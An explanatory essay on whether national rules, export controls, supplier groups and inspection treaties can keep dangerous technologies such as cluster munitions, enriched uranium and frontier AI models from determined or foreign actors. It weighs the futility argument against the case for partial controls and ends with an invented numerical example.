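# Can National Regulation Keep Dangerous Technologies out of Reach When Enforcement Stops at the Border?

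## What a national rule can and cannot reach

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off, and they kill farmers and children years later. Under the United Kingdom's *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010*, anyone who makes, buys, keeps or transfers a cluster munition, or helps someone else do so, risks up to 14 years in prison. In Israel, the state-owned company Tomer makes them lawfully. The Intercept, in *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), disclosed that the US Department of Defense had signed a $210 million contract with Tomer in September 2025 for a new artillery shell that releases nine bomblets. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the British Act puts into effect, so its ban does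 not bind them.

IMI Systems, another Israeli state firm, developed the shell under the name M999. Elbit Systems, a private company, bought IMI in 2018. After investors in countries that had signed the convention protested, Elbit cancelled the M999 and pledged to build no cluster weapons. The Israeli government set up Tomer without such limits, and the US Army adopted the M999 under a new name. An army document from 2024 still lists Elbit as a production partner, despite its pledge. The ban in other countries thus influenced an Israeli firm through its shareholders, but not the Israeli government.

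A state can make and enforce rules only for the people, firms and goods within its reach. Others can build, buy or copy a dangerous technology elsewhere, whether it is a uranium centrifuge, a nerve agent or an AI model. Some conclude that domestic rules are futile against determined or foreign actors. Others reply that even imperfect controls cause delay, raise costs, expose secret programmes and limit how many actors obtain the technology. Whether national rules can keep a dangerous technology out of reach is partly a legal question.

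### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce law over people, places and goods. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, divides it into making rules, judging cases and enforcing the result, and the limits on the three differ a good deal. These limits go back to the *Lotus* case, which arose when a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, Turkish nationals died, and Turkey put a Frenchman on trial. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice used the case to state a rule that still holds. Unless international law specifically permits it, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory, which means it cannot send its police or bailiffs there.

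The rule for making law is looser. A state may legislate for conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct, and three connections matter most for dangerous technologies. The plainest is territory. The British ban covers everyone in Britain, whatever their nationality. The second is nationality, which lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act*, the offences apply to UK nationals and UK legal entities anywhere in the world. A British engineer who took a job making shells at Tomer would therefore be committing a crime under British law, but an Israeli colleague would not. The effects principle goes furthest, because a state uses it to claim authority over foreigners abroad whose conduct has substantial consequences at home. American courts developed it in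 competition cases and European governments have since adopted it, though Kamminga finds no general agreement on exactly what it covers. States also claim authority over foreign threats to their security, on terms that are not well defined.

A law that relies on such connections to bind conduct abroad is an extraterritorial rule. The connection is usually a domestic product, a domestic firm or the national currency. In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle (2024) objects to much of this lawmaking on principle, arguing that a people has the right to choose the laws that govern it and that a foreign statute it never accepted overrides that choice. Criddle allows for laws on a state's own citizens abroad and for laws that repeat norms the other people has already accepted, by treaty for instance. The British ban would be acceptable on these terms, but a rule telling a foreign factory which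 foreign customers it may serve would be harder to justify.

The case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, illustrates how far enforcement can reach beyond the border. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li with evading sanctions imposed over sales to Iran, including to its missile programme, alleging that his front companies had passed more than 165 transactions in US dollars through the US financial system. Li and the money were in China, but foreign banks keep accounts at American banks to settle dollar payments. US law lets the government take money from such an account when it has good reason to believe that the foreign bank holds forfeitable funds overseas. The US Justice Department used this power to seize about $6.9 million.

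The United States did not capture Li, although the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Krzyzaniak (2023) reports in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* that, according to a later indictment, one of Li's companies was still involved in September 2022 in supplying Iran with graphite of a kind used in rocket nozzles. A German documentary had gathered circumstantial evidence that China, where Li lived, arrested him in 2019, which would make it the only state to have detained him.

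### The tools, in order of reach

Secrecy has the shortest reach. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton uses the term "develop and deny" for a state's policy of developing a technology and sharing it with no one. The United States applied this policy to all nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954. A milder form survives in commerce. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as black boxes, so that the operators never learn the classified design. Secrecy fails once somebody steals the secret or works it out independently.

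Domestic licensing governs what people may do inside the country, but it can miss the effects of their work elsewhere, as one of Acton's cases illustrates. In 2009 a joint venture of General Electric and Hitachi applied to build an American plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, using a process from an Australian company, Silex Systems. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It is dual-use, because slightly enriched uranium can fuel a reactor and highly enriched uranium can be made into a bomb. The application raised the questions of whether commercial success would encourage other governments to try lasers, whether a laser plant would be easier to hide, and whether the Australians would take the process to another country if Washington refused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that its responsibility in such matters was limited to the company's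 handling of classified information, and it granted the licence in 2012. Of the bodies with detailed knowledge of the process, only the applicant had studied the risk of proliferation, in an assessment that reportedly ran to seven pages, including three pages of biographies of the people who wrote it.

Export controls add a check at the border. An exporter needs government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge leave the country or pass to someone else abroad. The government can refuse permission or attach conditions to the sale. The United States has sold its most common type of power reactor abroad on conditions since the 1950s.

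Conditions on re-export still apply to goods after they leave the country. They are meant to stop diversion, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user through smuggling, shell companies or third countries. China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) sets out elaborate conditions for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Each seller must give the next buyer a signed declaration that the buyer also needs a Chinese permit before shipping the item on to another country.

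The same notice contains a full extraterritorial rule. For example, a German firm needs Beijing's permission to sell a German-made magnet to a customer in South Korea if listed rare earths from China account for 0.1% or more of the magnet's value. The law firm Jones Day, in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), described the measures as China's first of this kind for foreign-made rare earth goods and as Chinese versions of two existing rules. The "de minimis" rule depends on how much controlled content a foreign product contains, while the "foreign direct product" rule, which Washington uses to restrict advanced chips, depends on whether the product's maker used controlled technology.

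Such rules provoke governments as well as firms. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it tried to penalise foreign firms dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated. Affected states protested and passed "blocking statutes", laws to counter the foreign rule. Kamminga records that Washington eventually suspended enforcement in both cases. China suspended its rule sooner, in November 2025, after a summit with President Trump and before the clause on foreign-made goods had taken effect. It has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

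Supplier groups address substitution, in which a buyer gets an equivalent from a supplier whom the rule does not bind. No single exporter can prevent this. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting governments agree on lists of nuclear-related equipment, materials and technology, including dual-use items, and each member controls those items through its own export law. This coordination is easier when there are fewer suppliers. By Acton's count, vendors from seven countries sell power reactors on the international market, while about 110 states have some ability to make the ordinary industrial components that nuclear plants also need.

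Treaties with inspections reach furthest because they let foreign officials into a country to check compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 member states, according to the United Nations in *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. The treaty commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with that ban through "safeguards". Its inspectors compare the nuclear material a state declares with what they find, and in states that have accepted an additional protocol they may also visit undeclared sites. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states.

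Inspectors cannot physically stop a government that has decided to build a bomb. Acton repeats the common comparison of inspections to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock, and adds that an alarm deters only if somebody is willing to act when it rings. The inspectors are also there by the government's consent, which is another application of the *Lotus* rule.

Most of these tools are supply-side controls, which limit access to a technology but do little to reduce demand for it. A treaty may also reduce demand if it persuades a government that its neighbours are holding back.

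### What "prevent access" can mean, and to whom

"Preventing access" to a technology can mean that nobody ever gets it, that fewer people get it, that people get it later, or that those who get it do less harm with it. People who disagree about whether controls prevent access may have different outcomes in mind, and for cluster munitions the answer depends on which outcome is meant.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has plainly not kept the weapons out of every country's hands. Mines Action Canada (2026), presenting that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, counted 18 countries that still produce them or reserve the right to, and the list in Humanity & Inclusion (2026) includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Poland and Greece. The convention's record looks better if the goal is for fewer countries to have them. It has 112 member states, and researchers have confirmed no production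 by any of them since they joined. However, many of the 112 had probably never planned to make a cluster bomb, so not all of them count as successes, and Lithuania left in March 2025.

Delay is harder to judge. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, and the American contract came about five years later. It is unclear how much of that gap was due to the investors and how much to slow American procurement. As for reducing harm, the United States stayed outside the convention but adopted a policy in 2008 of moving to munitions of which fewer than 1% fail to explode, then loosened it in 2017. Better fuses are supposed to bring the new shell within the 1% target, but its actual failure rate may be higher. The maker of an earlier Israeli model advertised a rate of hazardous duds below 0.1%, but researchers who examined strikes from the 2006 war in Lebanon found that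 about 10% had failed to go off.

The effect of a national rule also depends on who wants the technology. A determined state will accept high costs and long delays to get it. Acton thinks domestic oversight is unlikely to help against such a government, which can also afford the programme. Enriching uranium on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, which is far easier for a government to find than for a laboratory. Other states, and most firms, will give up if the cost rises enough. Elbit, at least in public, gave up a product that its investors disliked.

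Groups and individuals may be as determined as a state and harder to deter, but they have fewer means. Acton thinks most experts would agree that no such group could make its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so guarding the existing stocks closes the main route to a bomb. But that is because producing these materials takes large industrial plants, and the same limit may not apply to a technology that one person can copy or grow.

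Much of the dispute over national controls comes from confusing three questions: whether controls can stop a determined state, whether they limit how many states get the bomb, and whether they slow down the states that try. Pakistan enriches uranium with centrifuge technology taken illicitly from Urenco, and critics can fairly cite that as a failure to stop one determined state. Defenders can reply that, by Acton's count, 71 states conduct significant nuclear activities and only a handful have the bomb, though this leaves open whether controls or a lack of interest kept the others out. Spector and Murauskaite (2014) write in *Countering Nuclear Commodity Smuggling* that restrictions on nuclear trade are "widely credited with slowing" the programmes that worry other governments. To use Pakistan as evidence against that claim, a critic would have to consider how long its programme would have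 taken without the restrictions.

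## The case that national controls fail against determined and foreign actors

Critics of national controls have a better argument than a list of failures such as Pakistan's. It is short and does not depend on any single case:

1. People outside the country can get the technology, or something just as good, from sources that the country's law does not reach.
2. The people most likely to misuse the technology are the least likely to obey a rule against it.
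3. So the rule binds people who would have done no harm and misses the ones who would.

Many critics add a fourth step, arguing that the rule is worse than having no rule because it makes the country's own firms lose sales, and perhaps their technical lead.

The second premise seems the most likely to be true. A licensing offence will hardly deter someone who is already planning mass murder, and a foreign government does not answer to another country's courts. But an export control can work without the buyer's obedience. An American manufacturer can refuse to supply an Iranian missile programme whatever Iran thinks of American law. The argument therefore holds only if some capable supplier is beyond the law's reach or willing to break it, or if the buyer can manage without a supplier. This means it depends mostly on the first premise.

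### How a technology gets past a national rule

National controls fail most simply when a foreign supplier offers a substitute. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The next day a Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised its "borderless" access. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the release as a market response to the order. Washington has since reversed the order.

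The episode illustrates the third step of the argument well, because the order affected a great many harmless users. It is weaker evidence of substitution, because Graylin and Rosenwasser place the leading Chinese models at or near the frontier but do not compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos 5 at hacking, the ability that worried the department.

Diversion is older than American export controls. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and prominent Americans tried to get round the bans with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Modern cases include Li Fangwei's alleged front companies and smuggled AI chips. But diverted goods still have to come from a lawful producer, so diversion becomes harder if producers watch their customers.

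A buyer who can neither substitute nor smuggle may make the technology at home without controlled imports. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in 1975, after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus. The embargo lasted three years and left the Turkish forces badly short of supplies, and Turkey began to invest in its own arms industry. Turkey has since cut the share of its defence equipment bought abroad from 70% to 30%, according to the Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023). R. Scott Kemp argues that states can likewise build uranium centrifuges without foreign help.

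Rules on a country's own developers face a different problem, because the developers can leave. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this in *AI regulation* as a game with three moves. First, a government regulates conduct at home. Firms then comply, withdraw from the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while hoping to keep serving the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the move or extends its law to conduct abroad.

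Moving is hard for a firm with large physical assets and much easier for one that delivers over the internet. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law did not apply to the copying. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues find that such moves are "relatively rare", partly because firms expect governments to respond. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere.

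The last way controls can fail is by eroding the regulating country's lead. In 1999, for example, Congress tightened the licensing of commercial satellites after revelations that American manufacturers had improperly passed missile design information to China. Any satellite with a controlled American part then needed a licence, wherever the satellite came from. The American industry complained that foreign manufacturers were designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American arms rules. Congress reversed the change in 2013 but kept its ban on satellite exports to China. The firms that complained had an interest in looser rules, but it is plausible that a control aimed at China gave buyers in friendly countries a reason to avoid American suppliers.

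McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that if the United States accepts limits on its AI industry, other nations will catch up or race ahead.

### Koonin's three constraints on AI regulation

The fullest recent version of the futility argument comes from Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US Under Secretary for Science, in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Koonin distinguishes regulating the use of AI inside a country, in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, from regulating the development of ever more capable models. He accepts that rules on use are feasible and already in operation, but thinks three constraints defeat any attempt at comprehensive control of development.

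The first constraint is verification. Koonin ranks three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect work on them:

| Technology | What outsiders can detect, according to Koonin |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, reactors and test sites, which satellites, seismic monitors and air sampling can pick up, and special materials that inspectors can count |
| Biological weapons | Orders for dangerous DNA sequences, large trials on animals or people, and a vaccination campaign before an attack |
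| AI | Nothing equivalent |

Nuclear inspection has a mixed record even with these advantages, since Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time. Biological weapons need only a good laboratory, expertise and the right materials, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens. Koonin says AI is weakening this check because it may help people design sequences that are not in the screening databases. With AI itself, researchers publish the methods, companies sell the computing power, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin thinks a determined actor would need only "a credit card and a cloud account".

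The second constraint is self-interest. Governments gradually stop complying with agreements that hurt their interests, and Koonin cites the gap between climate pledges and actual emissions. An AI agreement would be harder to keep because AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the technology improved. Outsiders could check whether a democracy with open research was complying but not whether an authoritarian state was, so the agreement would hold back democracies while authoritarian states could cheat undetected.

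The third constraint is that AI is useful. A government that renounced advanced AI would give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, whereas most governments that renounced nuclear weapons gave up something their citizens never missed. Oncologists and farmers would oppose the decision, as would technology companies, and Koonin doubts that any administration could hold out for long.

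Verification matters most of these three constraints. If governments could check on one another, they would have less reason to fear being the only one to comply, which would ease the second constraint. Verification is also the easiest of the three to test against facts.

A national AI programme at the frontier has an enormous footprint, although Koonin writes that such a programme has no "unique observable footprint". Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026. That is more than a thousand times the few hundred million dollars that Acton gave as the minimum for enriching uranium on a meaningful scale. The $725 billion covers several companies and pays for running models as well as training them, but it buys large buildings full of chips that draw a great deal of electricity, and people living nearby notice them.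 New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres in June 2026, and Koonin's own paper mentions AI's energy needs as a cause of public opposition.

Koonin is right that a satellite image of a data centre does not show what the chips are doing. A cluster used to train a language model looks much like one used to sell advertising. An enrichment plant's purpose is also unclear from outside, so the IAEA sends inspectors in. Inspectors could visit large data centres too, but they would need permission to enter and a reliable way to verify how the chips are being used. McBride and Thierer think governments and companies are unlikely to grant such deep access to their systems.

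The claim is much stronger for smaller projects. Koonin's own example is a model with 70 billion parameters, well short of the frontier in 2026, trained on rented machines. Such a project could pass for ordinary commercial computing, and so could running a copy of somebody else's finished model. As older capabilities get cheaper, work that needs a conspicuous site today may also fit into rented space within a few years. McBride and Thierer noted in early 2025 that training the best systems was prohibitively expensive for many countries and companies, but they expected this to change quickly.

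Koonin also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI as a policy goal in itself, because it matters who is at the frontier. This is in tension with the idea that anybody can get there with a credit card and a cloud account, since no country would then have a lead to keep. A lead exists only while something that others need is scarce, such as chips, money or skilled people, and that scarcity gives supply-side controls a chance to work. Koonin could reply that the credit card buys a dangerous model rather than the best one. That is reasonable, but controls at the frontier might then still delay the most dangerous capabilities, even if they could do nothing about less advanced models.

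Koonin similarly treats relocation as a matter of degree. Banks cannot easily escape their supervisors, because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. But Koonin wants frontier AI companies in the United States to record their safety tests and incidents and open those records to a government body that could require changes, and presumably expects them to accept that much supervision. The rest of the programme is stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks, research into how models work, and narrow international agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons.

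### Foreign availability: the first premise as a legal test

American export law has a version of the first premise, called "foreign availability". In 1977 Congress told the government not to control goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless the president decided that national security required it. By 1988, amendments had barred the United States from keeping a unilateral national security control unless officials had found that the item was not available abroad, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

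The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of this with milder provisions. Its policy statement, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), is that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". The Act also requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up a process to assess whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the Act does not require that mechanism to remove the licence requirement.

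The detailed rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls. An exporter who wants a control lifted has to show four things:

- The target country can actually get the item, by making it or by buying it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
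- The quality is comparable, including performance, service life and ease of maintenance.
- The quantity is sufficient. For a country that the United States regards as a military concern, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add little.

If the Secretary agrees, the department lifts the national security control or grants the licence, unless there is a separate foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries to end the alternative supply.

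Few cases have led to decontrol. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Export Controls* (1988) that by July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 formal assessments and finished nine. Two led to decontrol, one for automatic saws that cut silicon wafers and the other for a type of infrared detector. In three more, the department concluded that the existing rules did not require a licence. In the other four, which included hard disk drives and aerial film, it found that the Soviet bloc could not get an adequate equivalent. A few more positive findings followed later that year, including one for ship propellers.

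The procedure then fell out of use. In 2014 an industry association asked for an assessment of chip-making equipment that uses plasma to etch circuits into silicon. It was the first assessment of its kind in more than 20 years, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*. American officials visited a company in China that made the equipment and a chip factory there that used a Chinese machine. A notice in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, announced that China could get comparable equipment in sufficient quantity from its own industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed removing the item from the list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The etching case is still the only decontrol assessment that the bureau's *Foreign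 Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* offers exporters as an example. In May 2026 the underlying rules still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, among the countries of concern.

Both sides can draw on this record. Four of the nine early cases had no adequate foreign equivalent, even though somebody had thought each one worth assessing, which counts against treating the first premise as a general truth. However, the process was biased against decontrol. Congress had envisaged decisions within 90 days, but some cases had been open for nearly four years. Commerce officials told GAO that the Defense Department often disputed findings that a product was available abroad and had never disputed a finding that it was not. The low number of decontrols is therefore weak evidence of how many controlled goods the Soviet bloc could have bought elsewhere.

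### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

Officials and arms manufacturers who oppose cutting off a customer use the same premise as a slogan. They argue that the customer will buy from Russia or China instead, so the United States will lose a sale and an ally without keeping any weapons out of use.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, replies that changing supplier is expensive. An air force that flies American jets also depends on American spare parts, training and maintenance, and any new aircraft has to work alongside its existing ones. Some buyers rely on American military aid that no other seller will match. For others, the alternative suppliers coordinate with Washington. The slogan is most accurate for rifles and other small arms, which many countries make to a similar standard, and least accurate for advanced fighters.

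Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles over American objections, and the United States expelled it from the programme to build the F-35 fighter. Turkey then pressed the United States for more F-16s rather than switching to Russian aircraft, and left the Russian missiles inactive because it feared losing Western aircraft sales. When the United States withheld arms in earlier disputes, Turkey had mostly turned to other NATO members, but several of them suspended their own sales after Turkish operations in Syria.

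Pakistan fits the slogan better. It bought more from China whenever the United States suspended sales, and China has supplied over 40% of its imported arms since the 1960s. But during the Cold War, China supplied mostly small arms and less advanced equipment. Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, the only other seller with weapons as sophisticated as America's, so for decades it had no equivalent replacements for American weapons. That has changed as Chinese arms have improved, although Pakistan still makes concessions to Washington to keep its F-16s flying.

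Two cases in a short policy brief cannot establish how often buyers switch, and the Stimson Center itself calls for a statistical study. The cases do show that the "someone else" in the slogan may sell something worse, or sell it much later. But Turkey's arms industry and China's exports both grew over the decades, so a refusal that worked well in 1980 would achieve less now. The reply also depends on the buyer continuing to need the seller. A company that builds its business on an American AI service still needs the provider, but anyone who downloads a model can keep using it without the developer's help.

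### Is regulation at home unilateral disarmament?

Applied to American AI developers, the futility argument is that the United States would be disarming unilaterally if it slowed its own companies while China left its companies unrestricted. McBride and Thierer argue that treaties will never bind illiberal states, which cheat when their security is at stake, and that the United States would be foolish to "tie its own hands". As evidence of China's attitude, they note that it declined to sign even a non-binding document on the military use of AI.

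Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls on AI cannot keep the United States ahead, but they reject the idea that it must therefore forgo rules at home. China's AI industry has advanced quickly even though China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021, synthetic media since 2022 and generative AI since 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a service to the public, and the regulator can fine or suspend them. More than 700 generative models had gone through this process by the end of 2025.

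This refutes the claim that China does not regulate AI, and it is good evidence that review before release need not cripple an industry. But it does not show that China restrains the development of dangerous capabilities. The filing rules include political controls on content, and they apply to services for the public, so they would not cover a model that the Chinese army built for its own use.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, even though Washington had allowed the sales and the chip was better than anything made in China. In their view, a country whose overriding goal was to build the most powerful AI quickly would have taken the better chip. But Beijing's aim was to build up demand for Chinese chips, so it may still have been competing, by accepting slower progress now in exchange for independence from American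 controls later.

"Disarmament" is a strong word for a rule that delays a model's release. The voluntary review that President Trump introduced by executive order in June 2026 takes place in the 30 days before release. A compulsory review of that length would give China the lead only if the United States were about a month ahead. A licensing system that held models back for a year would be more likely to do so. Neither McBride and Thierer nor Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate how long a given rule would delay a release, so it is hard to say which pair is right.

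### Which premises evidence can test

The first premise is a factual claim that has to be tested separately for each technology and date. The criteria for foreign availability are a good starting point because they cover the quality and quantity of a foreign equivalent as well as its existence. They leave out how long the buyer had to wait for it and how much it cost, and defenders of controls care about both.

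The second premise is partly factual, because historians can count how often governments have broken treaties they signed, and investigators can trace which suppliers cheated. But it also requires forecasting who is "most likely to misuse" a technology that hardly anyone has used yet.

The third step follows from the first two only if delay and expense make no difference. Researchers can look for both by comparing programmes that had foreign help with those that did not, and there have been enough uranium centrifuge programmes to attempt the comparison.

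The fourth step, that regulation makes a country lose its lead, is also a factual claim. Sales and performance gaps can be measured, but it is harder to estimate what they would have been without the rule. Even a good estimate would not settle how much commercial loss a country should accept for each year of delay, because that is a value judgement.

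## The case that partial controls still reduce harm

Defenders of national controls can accept much of the futility argument and still reject its conclusion that a rule achieves nothing if it misses the worst offenders. They argue that a partial control should be compared with no control at all, since nobody can offer perfect prevention.

The economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach in a 1969 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He objected to economists who compared an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal one when the real choice was between arrangements that could exist. Defenders of controls must meet the same standard by judging a control as officials will really run it, with slow licences, lost sales and missed smugglers.

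### How a leaky control can still work

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that export controls could not completely block the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But they would make a weapons programme harder and more expensive, and so "buy valuable time" for other measures to take effect. The Office expected controls to work best against nuclear weapons. It expected them to do little against biological weapons, because food and drug companies everywhere use the same basic equipment.

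Defenders rely on four effects: delay, higher cost, the exclusion of less capable seekers, and detection.

Controls cause delay by creating ordinary practical problems. A buyer who cannot order openly has to find a seller willing to break the law, and that seller may have two of an item when the programme needs fifty. Diverted equipment also arrives without a service contract, so a broken part can stop work for months. The Office thought that refusals by foreign suppliers had probably slowed the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes until both countries were ready to accept non-proliferation rules. It also suggested that without export controls Iraq might have built a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. These are informed guesses, as the Office did not estimate the length of either delay and admitted that the delay and cost of controls are probably impossible to quantify.

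Smugglers charge for the risk they run, so evasion costs money as well as time. In *Cross-Border Spillover*, Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) cite a press report that a handgun worth $125 in San Diego sold for three times as much across the border in Tijuana, and for $500 or more further south. A buyer may also have to use a worse method. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Pakistan gave up trying to produce plutonium when foreign help ended, and its uranium programme then relied heavily on theft, smuggling and the black market. Pakistan met the expense and still got the bomb, which shows the limit of cost as a barrier.

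Some seekers cannot afford the technology, and others see the price and never try to get it. The Office considered it "logical to assume" that controls deter some governments in this way, but did not estimate how many. This is the hardest of the four effects to document, because a programme that never began leaves no record to distinguish a deterred government from one that never wanted the weapon. Exclusion also depends on wealth rather than intent, so it keeps out poor universities as well as poor terrorist groups.

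Evading controls leaves traces that investigators can detect. Where no rule exists, a company ordering special steel for a missile looks like any other customer. Once the steel needs a licence, a dishonest buyer needs a front company, a false statement of use or a detour through a third country. Each of these involves documents and people who may talk. Li Fangwei's alleged front companies, for instance, left American prosecutors a trail of dollar payments. A single discovery can expose a whole programme. Investigators followed both shipments and informants to the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also agreed to tell one another when they refuse a licence for a dual-use item, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot simply try another.

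All these controls need staff to carry out checks. The Office found that the US Commerce Department had few resources for checking buyers and had planned and carried out its checks poorly. Technology may also make secret programmes easier to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between tools that help secret nuclear programmes and tools that help inspectors find them. In its scenario with the most powerful AI, where governments also start programmes because they expect to escape notice, the ten-year risk of undetected proliferation is 76%. A crash investment in detectors lowers this to about 59%. If the tools for proliferators improve fast enough, export controls and efforts to reduce demand for the weapons reduce the risk more than further spending on detectors does.

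Those percentages depend on assumptions about future AI and are not forecasts. Still, the model poses a problem for the argument that partial controls help by exposing violators. If nobody can detect violations, a control can only slow violators down, raise their costs and reduce their numbers.

### Ten seekers and one control: an invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much those effects can matter. Ten actors want a technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting it each year. A control cuts that chance to 5% for the seven who need imports, but doesn't affect the other three, who can make the technology themselves or buy it from a supplier outside the control.

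An actor whose yearly chance is p will still be without the technology after t years with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. The chance that it has succeeded by then is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of holders. After ten years:

- Without the control: 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 6.5 holders.
- With the control: 7 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) + 3 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 2.8 + 2.0 = 4.8 holders.

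The control has cut the number of holders by about 27%. It looks much less useful if the question is whether anybody has the technology. That chance is one minus the probability that all ten actors have failed in all ten years:

- Without the control: 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 99.997%.
- With the control: 1 − (0.95⁷⁰ × 0.9³⁰) = 99.9%.

The control does delay the first success a little. It lowers the chance that at least one actor succeeds in a given year from 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) to 49% (1 − 0.95⁷ × 0.9³). The mean wait for the first success is one divided by that chance, so it rises from about 1.5 years to 2.0.

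Whether this control is worth having depends on the kind of harm. Some harms grow with the number of people who hold the technology. Each additional criminal with a rifle, for example, adds to the shootings. Other harms need only one dangerous holder, as with an engineered germ that would spread round the world after a single release. A control that removes a quarter of the holders does much to reduce the first kind of harm. Against the germ, it provides a six-month delay, which is useful only if somebody uses the time to develop a vaccine or another defence.

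Making the control stricter would not remove this difference. If it stopped all seven importers, the expected number of holders would fall by 70%, to 2.0, but the chance of at least one holder would still be 96% after ten years, because the control would not stop the other three actors.

The result does depend on how easy the technology is to get. If each actor's chance is 1% a year and the control again halves it for seven of them, the picture changes:

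| After ten years | 10% a year, no control | 10% a year, control | 1% a year, no control | 1% a year, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected holders | 6.5 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Chance of at least one holder | 99.997% | 99.9% | 63% | 48% |
| Mean wait for the first holder | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 10.5 years | 15.8 years |

With a technology this hard to get, the same leaky control delays the first holder by more than five years and leaves an even chance that nobody has it after a decade. Whether controls can prevent single-holder harm therefore depends as much on the technology as on the control. Critics who say they cannot are more convincing about something one person can copy than about something that takes a large factory to make.

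Two of the assumptions make the control look more effective than it is. The first holder may sell or publish the technology, in which case the other nine can have it at once and even cumulative harm depends on the date of the first success. The benefit also shrinks over time. After 30 years in the 10% case, the expected number of holders is 9.6 without the control and 8.4 with it.

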